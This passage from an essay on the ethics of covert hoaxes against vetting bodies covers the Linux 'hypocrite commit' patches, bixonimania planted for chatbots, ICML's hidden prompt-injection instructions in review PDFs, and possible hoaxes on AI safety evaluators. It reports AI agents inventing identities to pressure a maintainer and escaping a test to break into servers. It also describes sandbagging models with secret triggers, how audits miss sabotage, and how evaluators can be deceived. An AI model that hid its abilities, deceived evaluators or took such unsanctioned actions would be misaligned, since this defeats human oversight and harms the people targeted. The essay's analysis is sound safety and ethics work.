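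The second pair differs in what happened after acceptance. Epstein withdrew his accepted papers, while the dog park paper stayed online for months. In 2009 Philip Davis, a graduate student at Cornell University, and his colleague Kent Anderson got a computer-generated paper accepted by *The Open Information Science Journal* and then withdrew it. The editor-in-chief resigned, so the hoax evidently had an effect without the paper being published.

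Several of Siebert and Schreven's interviewees thought that whether a hoax is acceptable depends on whether the hoaxer withdraws it before publication. One said that a published paper stays in the literature even after retraction. Al-Gharbi sees some use in letting a hoax be published, because insiders can hardly dismiss a critic as ignorant once their own journals have published him. But an acceptance letter shows nearly the same thing, and the extra embarrassment does not seem worth the risk that someone will rely on invented data, especially in medicine. Publishing Sokal's article was more defensible, since it contained no false data and he exposed it within three weeks. Bendiksen's decision to go ahead was also more defensible, because he wanted to know whether the festival's audience would notice too.

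In the last pair, one hoaxer sends a single fake to a journal and another plans a proper comparison of two fields, with 75 fakes for each. If editors and referees spend five hours on each fake, the single fake takes up five hours of their time and the comparison takes up 750. Counting only harm, the single fake is far better, but only the comparison could show whether one field is more gullible than the other.

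Either the stunt or the comparison could be justified if its author claims no more than it can show. The stunt might be worth five hours if many people rely on that journal. The comparison might be worth 750 hours if universities or governments are deciding which field to support, though probably not if the hoaxer is just curious. A stunt is hard to defend if its author announces a conclusion about a whole field, because he has deceived people without establishing that conclusion.

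American research rules also treat the comparison and the stunt differently. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which describes the comparison. They exclude journalism that focuses on the individuals it collects information about, and a stunt that exposes one group of editors might fall under that exclusion. The more informative project therefore faces more obstacles, but a plan to take 750 hours of strangers' time deserves more scrutiny than a prank on one editorial board. A hoaxer who avoids review because he is only exposing one journal should not then generalise from that journal to others.

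## Covert tests of software review, AI conferences and chatbots

Since 2020, people have run covert tests on new kinds of checker. Two researchers sent flawed code to the developers who review the Linux operating system, companies sent AI-written papers to conference workshops, and a medical researcher planted an invented disease where chatbots would find it. In 2026 the organisers of a large AI conference covertly tested their own reviewers. The testers had very different amounts of permission, which affected both what they could prove and what happened to them afterwards.

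### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of Linux, which runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list. Experienced developers called maintainers, some of them volunteers, decide whether to accept it. Users rely on them to keep out security holes.

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether an attacker could get a security hole past the Linux kernel's reviewers. Wu and Lu (2020) describe the method in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They looked for places in the kernel that were one condition short of a security hole, then wrote a tiny fix for a minor bug nearby that would also supply the missing condition. They planned to email the fix under a false name. If a maintainer approved it, they would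 point out the flaw at once and send a correct version, so that the bad code never reached users.

No maintainer had agreed to this, and Wu and Lu had not consulted their university's ethics board, because they thought they were studying a process and not people. In November 2020 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted their paper. When they posted the abstract on Twitter, other security researchers objected to the deception. The conference's chairs then told the pair to ask the board, which decided the study was not research on people.

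IEEE S&P (2021) later called this late request a mistake, because a board should rule before the experiment. The conference's committee also found that the researchers had told the board too little about what they did. But more detail might not have changed the ruling, since Princeton's board reached the same conclusion about the privacy emails that frightened small website owners.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), traced what happened to each patch.

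| What the researchers sent | What happened |
|---|---|
| A patch they meant to be flawed, which was valid because they had misunderstood the code | A maintainer accepted it |
| A copy of a bad patch that someone had submitted before | Maintainers quickly rejected it |
| A flawed fix | A reviewer quickly saw that it was wrong and explained how to correct it, but the sender ignored the advice |
| Another flawed fix | The maintainer found it incorrect and suggested a better way, and the sender apologised for the bother |
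| A sincere fix, sent from a false account by accident | Maintainers already knew that the sender's name, James Bond, was false, and ignored it |

None of the three flawed patches got through. The board, whose members are kernel developers, concluded that review had "worked as intended". Three patches are too few to establish that, since reviewers who let through half of such patches would still stop all three one time in eight. IEEE S&P adds that the maintainers may have rejected the patches for reasons other than the hidden flaws. The result still counts against the paper's claim that the trick could defeat code review.

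The researchers' safeguard also worked less well than they said. They asked the maintainer about the first patch after he accepted it, and he told them it was fine. Their paper still described it as incorrect, and it stayed in the kernel until a developer asked for its removal eight months later because of the false name. The patch did no harm because the researchers were wrong and the code was correct.

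Four of the conference's reviewers had recommended the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up. The reviewers judged the paper's claims without examining the patches, which the conference did not require them to do. IEEE S&P later found that the paper had described the patches ambiguously and sometimes misleadingly, and that the experiments did not support its main claims. So the study exposed a weakness in the conference's vetting, not the kernel's. As with Rosenhan's hospital stay, outsiders corrected the record by checking the deceivers' account against documents. This took less than six months from the paper's acceptance, rather than decades, because the kernel's mailing list is public.

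Wu and Lu could have learned much of what they wanted without deceiving anyone. Their study also analysed 138 old patches that had introduced bugs by accident, which showed that flawed patches get past reviewers. For the part that needed an experiment, IEEE S&P suggested a simulated software project, whose reviewers would know they were in a study. This might have been only slightly less realistic, since referees in Godlee's experiment at the *BMJ* did about as well when they knew about the test as when they did not.

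The worst consequences came in April 2021, when the Minnesota group sent a few more poor patches after seven months of silence. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, took them for another experiment and asked the group to stop. A member of the group replied that the new patches had nothing to do with the earlier study. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," Kroah-Hartman answered, in a message that Tom's Hardware quotes. He told maintainers to reject everything from the university, and the next day he began undoing its earlier contributions. Two days after the ban, the advisory board said that the university's patches seemed to be sincere, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

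By then developers had started checking years of old work. They reviewed 435 changes and found 349 correct. Commenters on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, noted that the board thanked 85 developers for their help. Nobody recorded the hours, but at 20 minutes to an hour per change, the review would have taken 145 to 435 hours, or roughly two to five hours per developer. Reading the original fake changes is unlikely to have taken more than a few hours.

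This is the best-documented case of a deception damaging the trust that vetting depends on. Maintainers would normally have sent back the poor patches of April 2021 with a comment, but because the group had lied to them, they came to suspect every earlier contribution from the university. Kroah-Hartman deserves some of the blame. One commenter at LWN thought he should not have banned a whole university and given maintainers extra work. Another replied that anyone who suspects sabotage should first undo everything doubtful and then investigate. The second view seems reasonable for software that so many people use, though the ban also affected colleagues who had deceived nobody.

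The checking found that more than 60 of the 435 changes, about one in seven, contained mistakes that reviewers had originally missed. Developers had already fixed 25 of them. Most of the changes came from one research group, so this isn't a rate for the kernel as a whole, but it is better evidence of what honest reviewers overlook than three fakes could be.

Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021, before the conference committee could vote on retracting it. In their letter (Wu and Lu, 2021), they wrote that they should have asked the community's leaders beforehand and did not want the study to become a model for others. Their department apologised too. IEEE S&P set up an ethics committee that could reject papers whatever their technical merit. The current Linux kernel documentation welcomes research on the code but requires that research on developers be "distinctly opt-in".

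AI agents might now deceive maintainers too. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities to press a maintainer into approving malicious code.

### AI-written papers at conference workshops

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main AI research conferences. Its workshops are smaller events with their own reviewers, and they usually accept a larger share of papers than the main conference. In March 2025, at least three companies, Sakana, Intology and Autoscience, said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers written by their AI systems.

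Sakana told ICLR's leaders in advance and got the reviewers' consent. Intology and Autoscience did neither, an ICLR spokesperson confirmed in TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). Several academics complained that those two companies were exploiting unpaid reviewers for publicity. One was the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the University of California, San Diego, according to All Global News' *AI Startups Accused of Misusing Peer Review*.

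These submissions were not quite hoaxes, because the companies wanted to show what their AI could do, not that the reviewers were careless, and they concealed who had written the papers. A sound argument stays sound whoever wrote it, as Weinberg's example of the insincere economist suggests, so accepting one of these papers was not necessarily a mistake. But reviewers give their time partly to help colleagues, and they might reasonably have refused to review papers for a company's demonstration.

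Sakana seems to have lost very little evidence by asking permission first. By its own account, it told the reviewers that some submissions might be AI-written but not which ones. It sent three papers, one of which scored well enough for acceptance, and withdrew that paper before publication. Reviewers who know that a paper may be AI-written will, if anything, read it more suspiciously, so an acceptance from them is at least as impressive as one from reviewers who suspect nothing. A company that wanted to show that reviewers fail to notice AI writing would have had more reason to keep quiet, because a warning would prompt them to look for it.

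Permission also made the result easier to check. Sakana had agreed the test with the organisers, so the organisers knew that one of its three papers had passed. If Intology or Autoscience had sent ten papers and announced only the two that were accepted, readers would have had to rely on the company to disclose the other eight.

Comparing the three companies is still a poor test of the effect of consent, because they used different AI systems and may have had different amounts of human help. Scientific American reports that Intology later got a paper past the reviewers of a major conference on computational linguistics, but that people checked the results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers. Even with consent, someone independent would have to watch the work or inspect the records to establish how much of a paper the AI produced.

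By its next conference, ICLR had written rules for such cases. Authors who use AI must say so and take responsibility for what it produces. In a post about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, before sending them to reviewers. A company that repeated the unannounced test today would be breaking a rule it had accepted by submitting. Companies therefore have more reason to ask first, and Sakana had already shown that organisers will sometimes agree.

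### An invented disease for chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, wanted to know whether chatbots would repeat medical nonsense they found online. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly made people's eyes sore and itchy after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers shared online before peer review) about it in early 2024.

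Anyone who read the preprints could have seen that they were a hoax. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name means roughly "lying loser", was listed at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent Californian city. Mind Matters lists further clues, including thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy from *Star Trek*, funding from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the sentence "this entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström says in Nature's *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* that she chose the disease's name because doctors use "mania" only for psychiatric conditions and would know that no eye disease could have such a name.

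Within weeks the leading chatbots were describing bixonimania as real. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American's podcast that she had not expected them to take preprints so seriously, since these are "academia's sort of tabloids".

A chatbot is not a vetting institution in the full sense, because its maker does not promise that it has checked each source. But many people use chatbots as though the sources had been checked, and the companies know this. The experiment shows that a few pages on the open web can be enough to get a made-up disease into a chatbot's answers, even when those pages include a statement that it isn't real. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it used only one disease and had no comparison.

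The Slop's *Researchers invented fake disease AI believed every word* describes work by Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, who tested 20 language models and found that they made more things up when the text looked like clinical writing. Omar and colleagues also tested six chatbots, which went along with fabricated material in 50% to 82% of cases. These studies measure how often models make such errors, which the bixonimania experiment could not do, and they leave no false medical papers on the internet. However, they do not show whether a chatbot will find a fake on its own, which the planted bixonimania papers were meant to test.

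Osmanovic Thunström could have invented ten conditions, described five in papers that admitted the invention and five in papers that did not, and then asked each chatbot about all ten and about ten real but obscure diseases. If the chatbots had repeated both kinds of fake equally often, they would evidently have been ignoring the admissions. If they had also doubted that half the real diseases existed, some of their apparent caution about the fakes would have been guesswork.

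The most embarrassing result was unplanned. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their article once the hoax came out. The researchers could have avoided the mistake by reading the preprints, which included thanks to the fictional Starfleet Academy. Their referees were less likely to catch it, since the preprints did exist and few referees open every reference in a manuscript.

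The ethics of the experiment are harder to judge than those of a hoax on a journal, because the people most at risk were patients with sore eyes, not the makers of the chatbots or the preprint server. Osmanovic Thunström took some care to protect them by picking a mild complaint with a silly name. But the clues to the hoax protected only people who read the papers. A chatbot repeats the diagnosis without the sentence saying it is invented, and someone who asks about itchy eyes is unlikely to know what "mania" means to a psychiatrist. Bohannon's chocolate study had the same defect, since only people who looked up the journal and the data could see the joke.

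That is a reason to keep such an experiment short. She had her main result within weeks, but the preprints, which the server has since removed, stayed up long enough to mislead researchers who published in *Cureus*. When the chatbots first repeated the claim, the team could have replaced the text with a plain notice that bixonimania was an invention, then measured how long the chatbots took to correct themselves. The notice would have protected patients, and the measurement would have been useful. Nature's report appeared in April 2026, about two years after the first posts, whereas Sokal revealed his hoax three weeks after publication.

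There is still a fair case for the experiment. Millions of people ask chatbots medical questions, and they rely on them far more than anyone relied on *Social Text*. If she had warned the companies that make the chatbots, they could have fixed the answers about this one invented disease. She also took up no referee's time. The deception seems defensible on those grounds, but leaving the false papers online for so long does not.

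### Hidden instructions for conference reviewers

In the fourth case, the institution itself ran the test. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) receives so many papers that, with few exceptions, each must have an author who will review other submissions. For the 2026 meeting, the organisers let reviewers choose between a strict rule that banned any use of AI language models and a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers applied the strict rule only to people who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

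*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reviews written by chatbots. The researchers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling language models to include both phrases in any review. People would not normally see the instruction, but a language model would read it. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form would submit a review containing both phrases. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

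The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Someone read every flagged review to make sure the reviewer was not simply pointing out the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the authors who had to review in return for submitting had broken the rule. The organisers first announced that there were 506 of these authors, but the correct number was 398.

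This is very strong evidence against individuals. The organisers put the chance that even one of the reviews was flagged by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. They did not use software that guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text, which is much less reliable.

The test is much weaker evidence of how common the cheating was. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people whom the rules allowed to use AI for some purposes. The rate among those who had promised not to must have been higher, but the organisers did not report how many reviews that group wrote. The test also missed some violations. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in trials, so even if every cheat had pasted a chatbot's answer, there could have been up to about 1,000 cases. Reviewers who rewrote the answer in their own words would have escaped, and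 the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The test therefore caught mostly careless people, and there were at least 795 violations and possibly far more.

The organisers also say that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. The hidden phrases show only that someone broke a promise. A planted error of the kind that Baxt and Godlee used would have tested the quality of the reviews.

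During the dispute over the Linux patches, a commenter at LWN compared them to the false phishing emails that many employers send to see which staff will click. Another pointed out that, unlike the patches, those emails have a manager's approval, and the employees have usually accepted terms that allow monitoring. ICML's covert test of its own reviewers was much closer to the employers' emails than to the Minnesota researchers' patches. The reviewers had chosen the rule, and ICML had told them beforehand in its *Peer-review Ethics* that the organisers would investigate misconduct and might reject the papers of those responsible.

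The hidden sentence also took no time from honest reviewers, whereas a fake manuscript takes up a referee's evening. It hardly deceived them either, since the false instruction was addressed to a machine they had promised not to use. The test is a little harder to justify for the permissive group, because the organisers marked every paper. A reviewer who was allowed to ask a chatbot for help understanding a paper might have got an answer with two strange phrases in it. ICML took no action against these reviewers, but it would have been fairer to leave their copies unmarked.

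The penalty is easier to criticise than the test. When the organisers rejected a paper because of one author, the co-authors lost months of work over a review they had not written and could not have read. ICML had warned everybody that this could happen, and a penalty that fell only on reviewers without papers would have deterred very few. A student whose supervisor pasted in a chatbot's review may still feel that the warning was not meant for them. The conference could have barred the offenders from submitting the following year and let their co-authors' papers go ahead.

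When the organisers deleted the 795 reviews, the people who manage them also had to find replacements in the middle of the process. There was also a worry that reviewers whose own papers had just been rejected might stop answering messages about other papers. These problems came from enforcing the rule, and an institution that only wants to learn how many reviewers break it could avoid most of them. It could count the violations, publish the rate, and announce that violations the next year would have consequences. That would have been gentler than what ICML did, but authors would have received decisions based on reviews that the organisers knew a machine had written.

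## Would a hoax on AI safety evaluators be justified?

AI safety evaluators test new AI systems for dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as skill at hacking or a habit of deceiving the people in charge. Companies and governments use their findings, which the public can do little to check. A hoaxer might reasonably think that no vetting institution matters more. None of the well-known hoaxes has targeted an AI safety evaluator, although an evaluator that caught a fake might have kept it confidential. The arguments therefore have to be about hypothetical hoaxes.

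### Who vets AI systems in late 2026

Developers check their own systems first. Anthropic, for example, has an Alignment Stress-Testing team that reviews the company's risk reports. Some governments also run testing institutes, such as the UK's AISI. In July 2026, AISI reported on five leading models that had to solve hacking puzzles within strict rules. All five tried to break the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Evaluators therefore know that a model may cheat on a test, but they have much less protection against a developer who cheats.

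The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit with fewer than 30 technical staff. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models. It also advises the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. METR needs the companies' cooperation for most of its work. Twelve of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

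METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what evaluators take on trust in such a partnership. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistency.

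In one of its answers, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Evaluators care about such pressure because it can teach a model to leave its real intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Both sides behaved well, but the correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to look again. METR has acknowledged that its current practices would not be robust to a developer who tried to game the review.

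| Who vets | What they mainly examine | What they mostly take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own review team | Internal test results and drafts of risk reports | Colleagues have passed on everything important |
| A government institute | A model that the developer lends it | The developer will release the same model |
| An independent evaluator | A model, plus confidential answers from the developer | The answers about training and monitoring are true |
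| A regulator | Documents that the law requires | The documents are accurate, unless something prompts an investigation |

### What a hoaxer would hope to show

A hoax on these bodies could take two general forms. Someone could alter a system before evaluators receive it, so that it conceals an ability or a bad tendency, which would test whether they can find the flaw. Someone could also send evaluators an invented report of dangerous behaviour, which would test whether they check what people tell them. Outsiders could alter a model that is free to download, but only an insider could alter a company's unreleased model.

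The best argument for a hoax is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information. It could also redact that information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

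That is a weakness, though METR disclosed it itself, and the companies had no right to approve the report. Dependence has not made METR uncritical. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that one section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse. But an evaluator can openly disagree with a company's reasoning and still fail to notice that the company has lied about a fact.

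Few evaluators publish figures on how often they miss problems in their ordinary work. A hoaxer could also argue that evaluators would take extra care over an announced test. Knowing about a test made little difference to the *BMJ*'s referees, but a referee who misses a planted error loses nothing. An evaluator's reputation might depend on the score, which gives evaluators more reason to take extra care.

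### What a hoax would cost

Evaluators are scarce, and a thorough evaluation takes far longer than refereeing a paper. In an AISI experiment, a team of three or four people had 240 working hours to examine five models, or 48 hours per model. A fake that took up 48 hours of METR's time would use more than a week of one person's work, perhaps in the week before a company released a real system.

A false finding could also affect a real product. If evaluators cleared an altered model, a company might release it, or a government might worry less about a real danger. An invented report of danger could delay a harmless system. A hoaxer usually has months to withdraw a fake paper after referees accept it, but decisions about AI releases can be made within days.

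The damage to access might last longer. Companies let outsiders see unreleased models because they expect the outsiders to keep them secret. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, in which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. A company that learned that one of its own staff had used this arrangement to carry out a hoax might well end it. When the Linux developers lost trust in one research group, they treated a whole university's honest work as suspect. Evaluators would have the same reason to distrust every employee who contacted them.

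Critics might add that a successful hoax would publish a method for fooling evaluators. Researchers already publish methods for hiding a model's abilities, including the AISI team that built models with hidden abilities, so this objection is weaker than it looks. But those researchers developed defences alongside the methods, whereas a hoax would show attackers what had worked against a particular evaluator, possibly before the evaluator could fix the problem.

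A hoax would also provide poor evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful evaluator misses a well-hidden flaw 50% of the time and a careless one misses it 90% of the time. A successful hoax is then only 1.8 times as likely with the careless evaluator, so it should raise a 20% estimate of the chance of carelessness to only about 31%. METR has also already conceded that a determined developer could get round its checks, so its staff would learn nothing new from a hoax that showed this.

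### What the law forbids

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, anyone who gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or a notified body (a certifier that assesses some high-risk products) in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if they give misleading answers to a formal request for information.

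California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but this would not protect a deliberate lie. The ban is not limited to statements made to officials, so a company's lie to METR might well violate it.

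These laws would apply much more easily to a company than to a lone hoaxer, because an outsider who volunteers an invented report is not a frontier developer or replying to a request. But knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the hoaxer plans to confess. An engineer who secretly altered a model could also expose their employer to fines for statements the company believed were true.

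Existing protections for good-faith researchers would not cover a hoax either. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their products in good faith. Both measures concern probing a system without its maker's permission, not lying to the people who evaluate it.

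### Planting a flaw and letting auditors hunt for it

The obvious alternative to a hoax is a known-answer test that uses AI systems instead of papers. One team plants flaws in some of the systems, and another team looks for them without knowing which systems are clean. Everyone has agreed to take part, no real release depends on the outcome, and the results on the clean systems can be used to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

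Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit invented biases in the software that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data succeeded. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and it failed. This is worrying because outside evaluators often have no more access than the fourth team, but one team's failure is not enough to prove that access made the difference.

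METR thought the result gave little evidence about the problems that matter most. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easily triggered, so it was unsurprising that people found them. METR doubted whether Anthropic would catch something subtler or rarer.

Later that year, AISI set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. The attacking team built five models. Two imitated a much weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the attackers gave two of them distracting habits, such as switching between languages or overusing double negatives.

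In the first phase the auditors had 160 working hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were confident about deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would give a result this bad about one time in five.

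In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked example restored its hidden ability. The auditors now got two models right, but they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, Oak, and ran out of time to try the training on its weak spot. The researchers later found that the same method would probably have caught Oak. Training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

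The researchers say they cannot estimate a general detection rate from one team of auditors and ten models, five of which came from a practice round. They add that their sandbaggers resembled models a malicious developer might build, and that models that learned to hide their abilities by accident might be easier or harder to catch.

A newer experiment is large enough to give usable rates. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors could spot deliberately ruined research. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out 10 original projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach wrong conclusions. In one, the researcher trained a model on half as much data as before, which weakened the effect under study. Twenty-five auditors with varying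 experience completed 104 audits. They had AI assistance, complete logs of the work and 90 minutes for each audit, and could rerun experiments.

The auditors did little better than chance. When we compare an audit of a sabotaged project with an audit of an honest one, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. At a fairly natural cutoff, auditors flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. They fully identified a given act of sabotage only 17% of the time, and no auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 acts.

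The strongest AI auditors probably did better than the humans, even though they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked the sabotaged project as more suspicious 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage. There were only ten underlying projects, so chance could explain its lead.

These auditors had also been told to expect sabotage half the time. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of real projects involved sabotage, about 1.6% of alarms would be correct. A hoax that submits only fakes can't produce this figure, because it includes no honest projects on which to measure false alarms.

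Known-answer tests can also compare methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses. It named the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58% using a tool that had another model write many varied prompts. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a normal model. *AuditBench* also found that hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models trained on written descriptions of them than in models trained on examples. An evaluator that practised only on models trained on descriptions would therefore overestimate its skill.

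Simple checks sometimes catch flaws that more sophisticated ones miss. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes planted flaws in programs that predict whether patients will die or become dependent. In all three attempts, a language model noticed that the researchers had reversed the effect of age in one program but missed a reversed effect of a visual-spatial disorder. A fixed script found both reversals.

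A hoaxer could learn most of what they want to know about auditors' skill from these experiments, but less about ordinary practice. AISI's auditors had the models' complete internal files and no commercial relationship to protect, whereas METR often works with less access and needs to be invited back. Testing the effect of these differences requires some surprise.

### A period of unannounced tests

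Evaluators can be tested by surprise without an unsanctioned hoax. An evaluator and several developers could agree that a few of the systems sent for evaluation over the next year would contain planted flaws. The evaluator's staff would consent beforehand but would not know which systems had the flaws. An independent person would keep a sealed, dated description of every flaw and reveal it before the evaluator shared any conclusions externally. That last rule matters most because it stops a false finding from influencing a release.

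The companies have already accepted similar tests. METR lists exercises in which it attacked the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents, and METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic. In its 2025 review, METR also advised Anthropic to test its monitors on models with planted flaws. An evaluator that recommends such tests to companies could hardly object to being tested in the same way.

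Whether the tests are worth running would depend on a few details. If an evaluator found a real problem, the developer might claim it was part of a test. The sealed record would settle this, because it lists every test. Staff who expect fakes might also begin to suspect genuine systems, as hospital staff began to suspect genuine patients after Rosenhan warned them to expect fake ones. Evaluators should therefore record how suspicious they are of every system, starting some months before the tests begin.

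Two fakes a year at 48 hours each would take about two and a half working weeks, which donors could pay for separately. But collecting 20 results would take ten years, and if evaluators missed ten of the fakes, their true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Several evaluators could pool their results, but it would be more practical to use announced games to measure how often auditors miss a flaw, and a few surprise fakes to check that they don't do much worse in their ordinary work.

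An evaluator that expected to do badly could still refuse to be tested. Governments could then order tests, as Congress does through the Government Accountability Office. Until governments have that power, donors and developers could draw their own conclusions from a refusal.

### An insider who doubts the checks

Employees of AI companies are best placed to hoax an evaluator, and some have reason to doubt that evaluators hear the whole truth. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR. Nobody has accused them of a hoax, but their case suggests how risky even open contact with an evaluator can be.

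OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but it has not said publicly what the three shared. An early account, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

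ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers say that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

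Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have passed on something that company policy forbade. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing what the researchers sent, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish it. An independent person who could see the material could settle the question, or at least narrow it. More of the burden of proof falls on OpenAI, since it made the accusation and holds the evidence.

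The dismissals are not a good argument for a hoax, because although they make the open route look dangerous, a hoax would be more dangerous. An employee who secretly altered a model would certainly have broken the company's rules and could hardly claim to have been doing their job. Evaluators would also have to wonder whether the next employee who contacted them was telling the truth, so honest insiders would be the most likely to suffer.

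Legally protected reporting is a better option for insiders than a hoax, but the protection is incomplete. SB 53 protects employees who assess serious AI risks if they report certain dangers or violations to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to act. It does not cover reports to an independent nonprofit such as METR. Extending the protection to reports made to approved evaluators would do far more than a hoax to correct developers' false statements, because employees who know the truth could tell the evaluators.

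### Three invented proposals

Three imaginary plans show how the six premises of the case for hoaxes apply.

A campaigner invents a research group and sends a government institute a report that a popular chatbot gives working instructions for making a poison. She will confess if the institute repeats the claim. An engineer at an AI company secretly alters a new model so that it hides its skill at hacking, and will confess once outside evaluators have published their findings. A university researcher suspects a firm that sells "AI safety" badges for websites, because it has approved several chatbots within an hour of payment, including three that plainly failed its published standard. She builds twenty small chatbots that nobody else uses, ten that meet the standard and ten that fail it in ways a few minutes of testing would reveal, and applies for badges under false company names.

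| Premise | The campaigner's report | The engineer's altered model | The researcher's chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on the checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they trust the badge |
| There is specific reason for suspicion | No | Partly, since auditors miss hidden flaws in experiments | Yes |
| No open or permitted method would work | False | False | Probably true |
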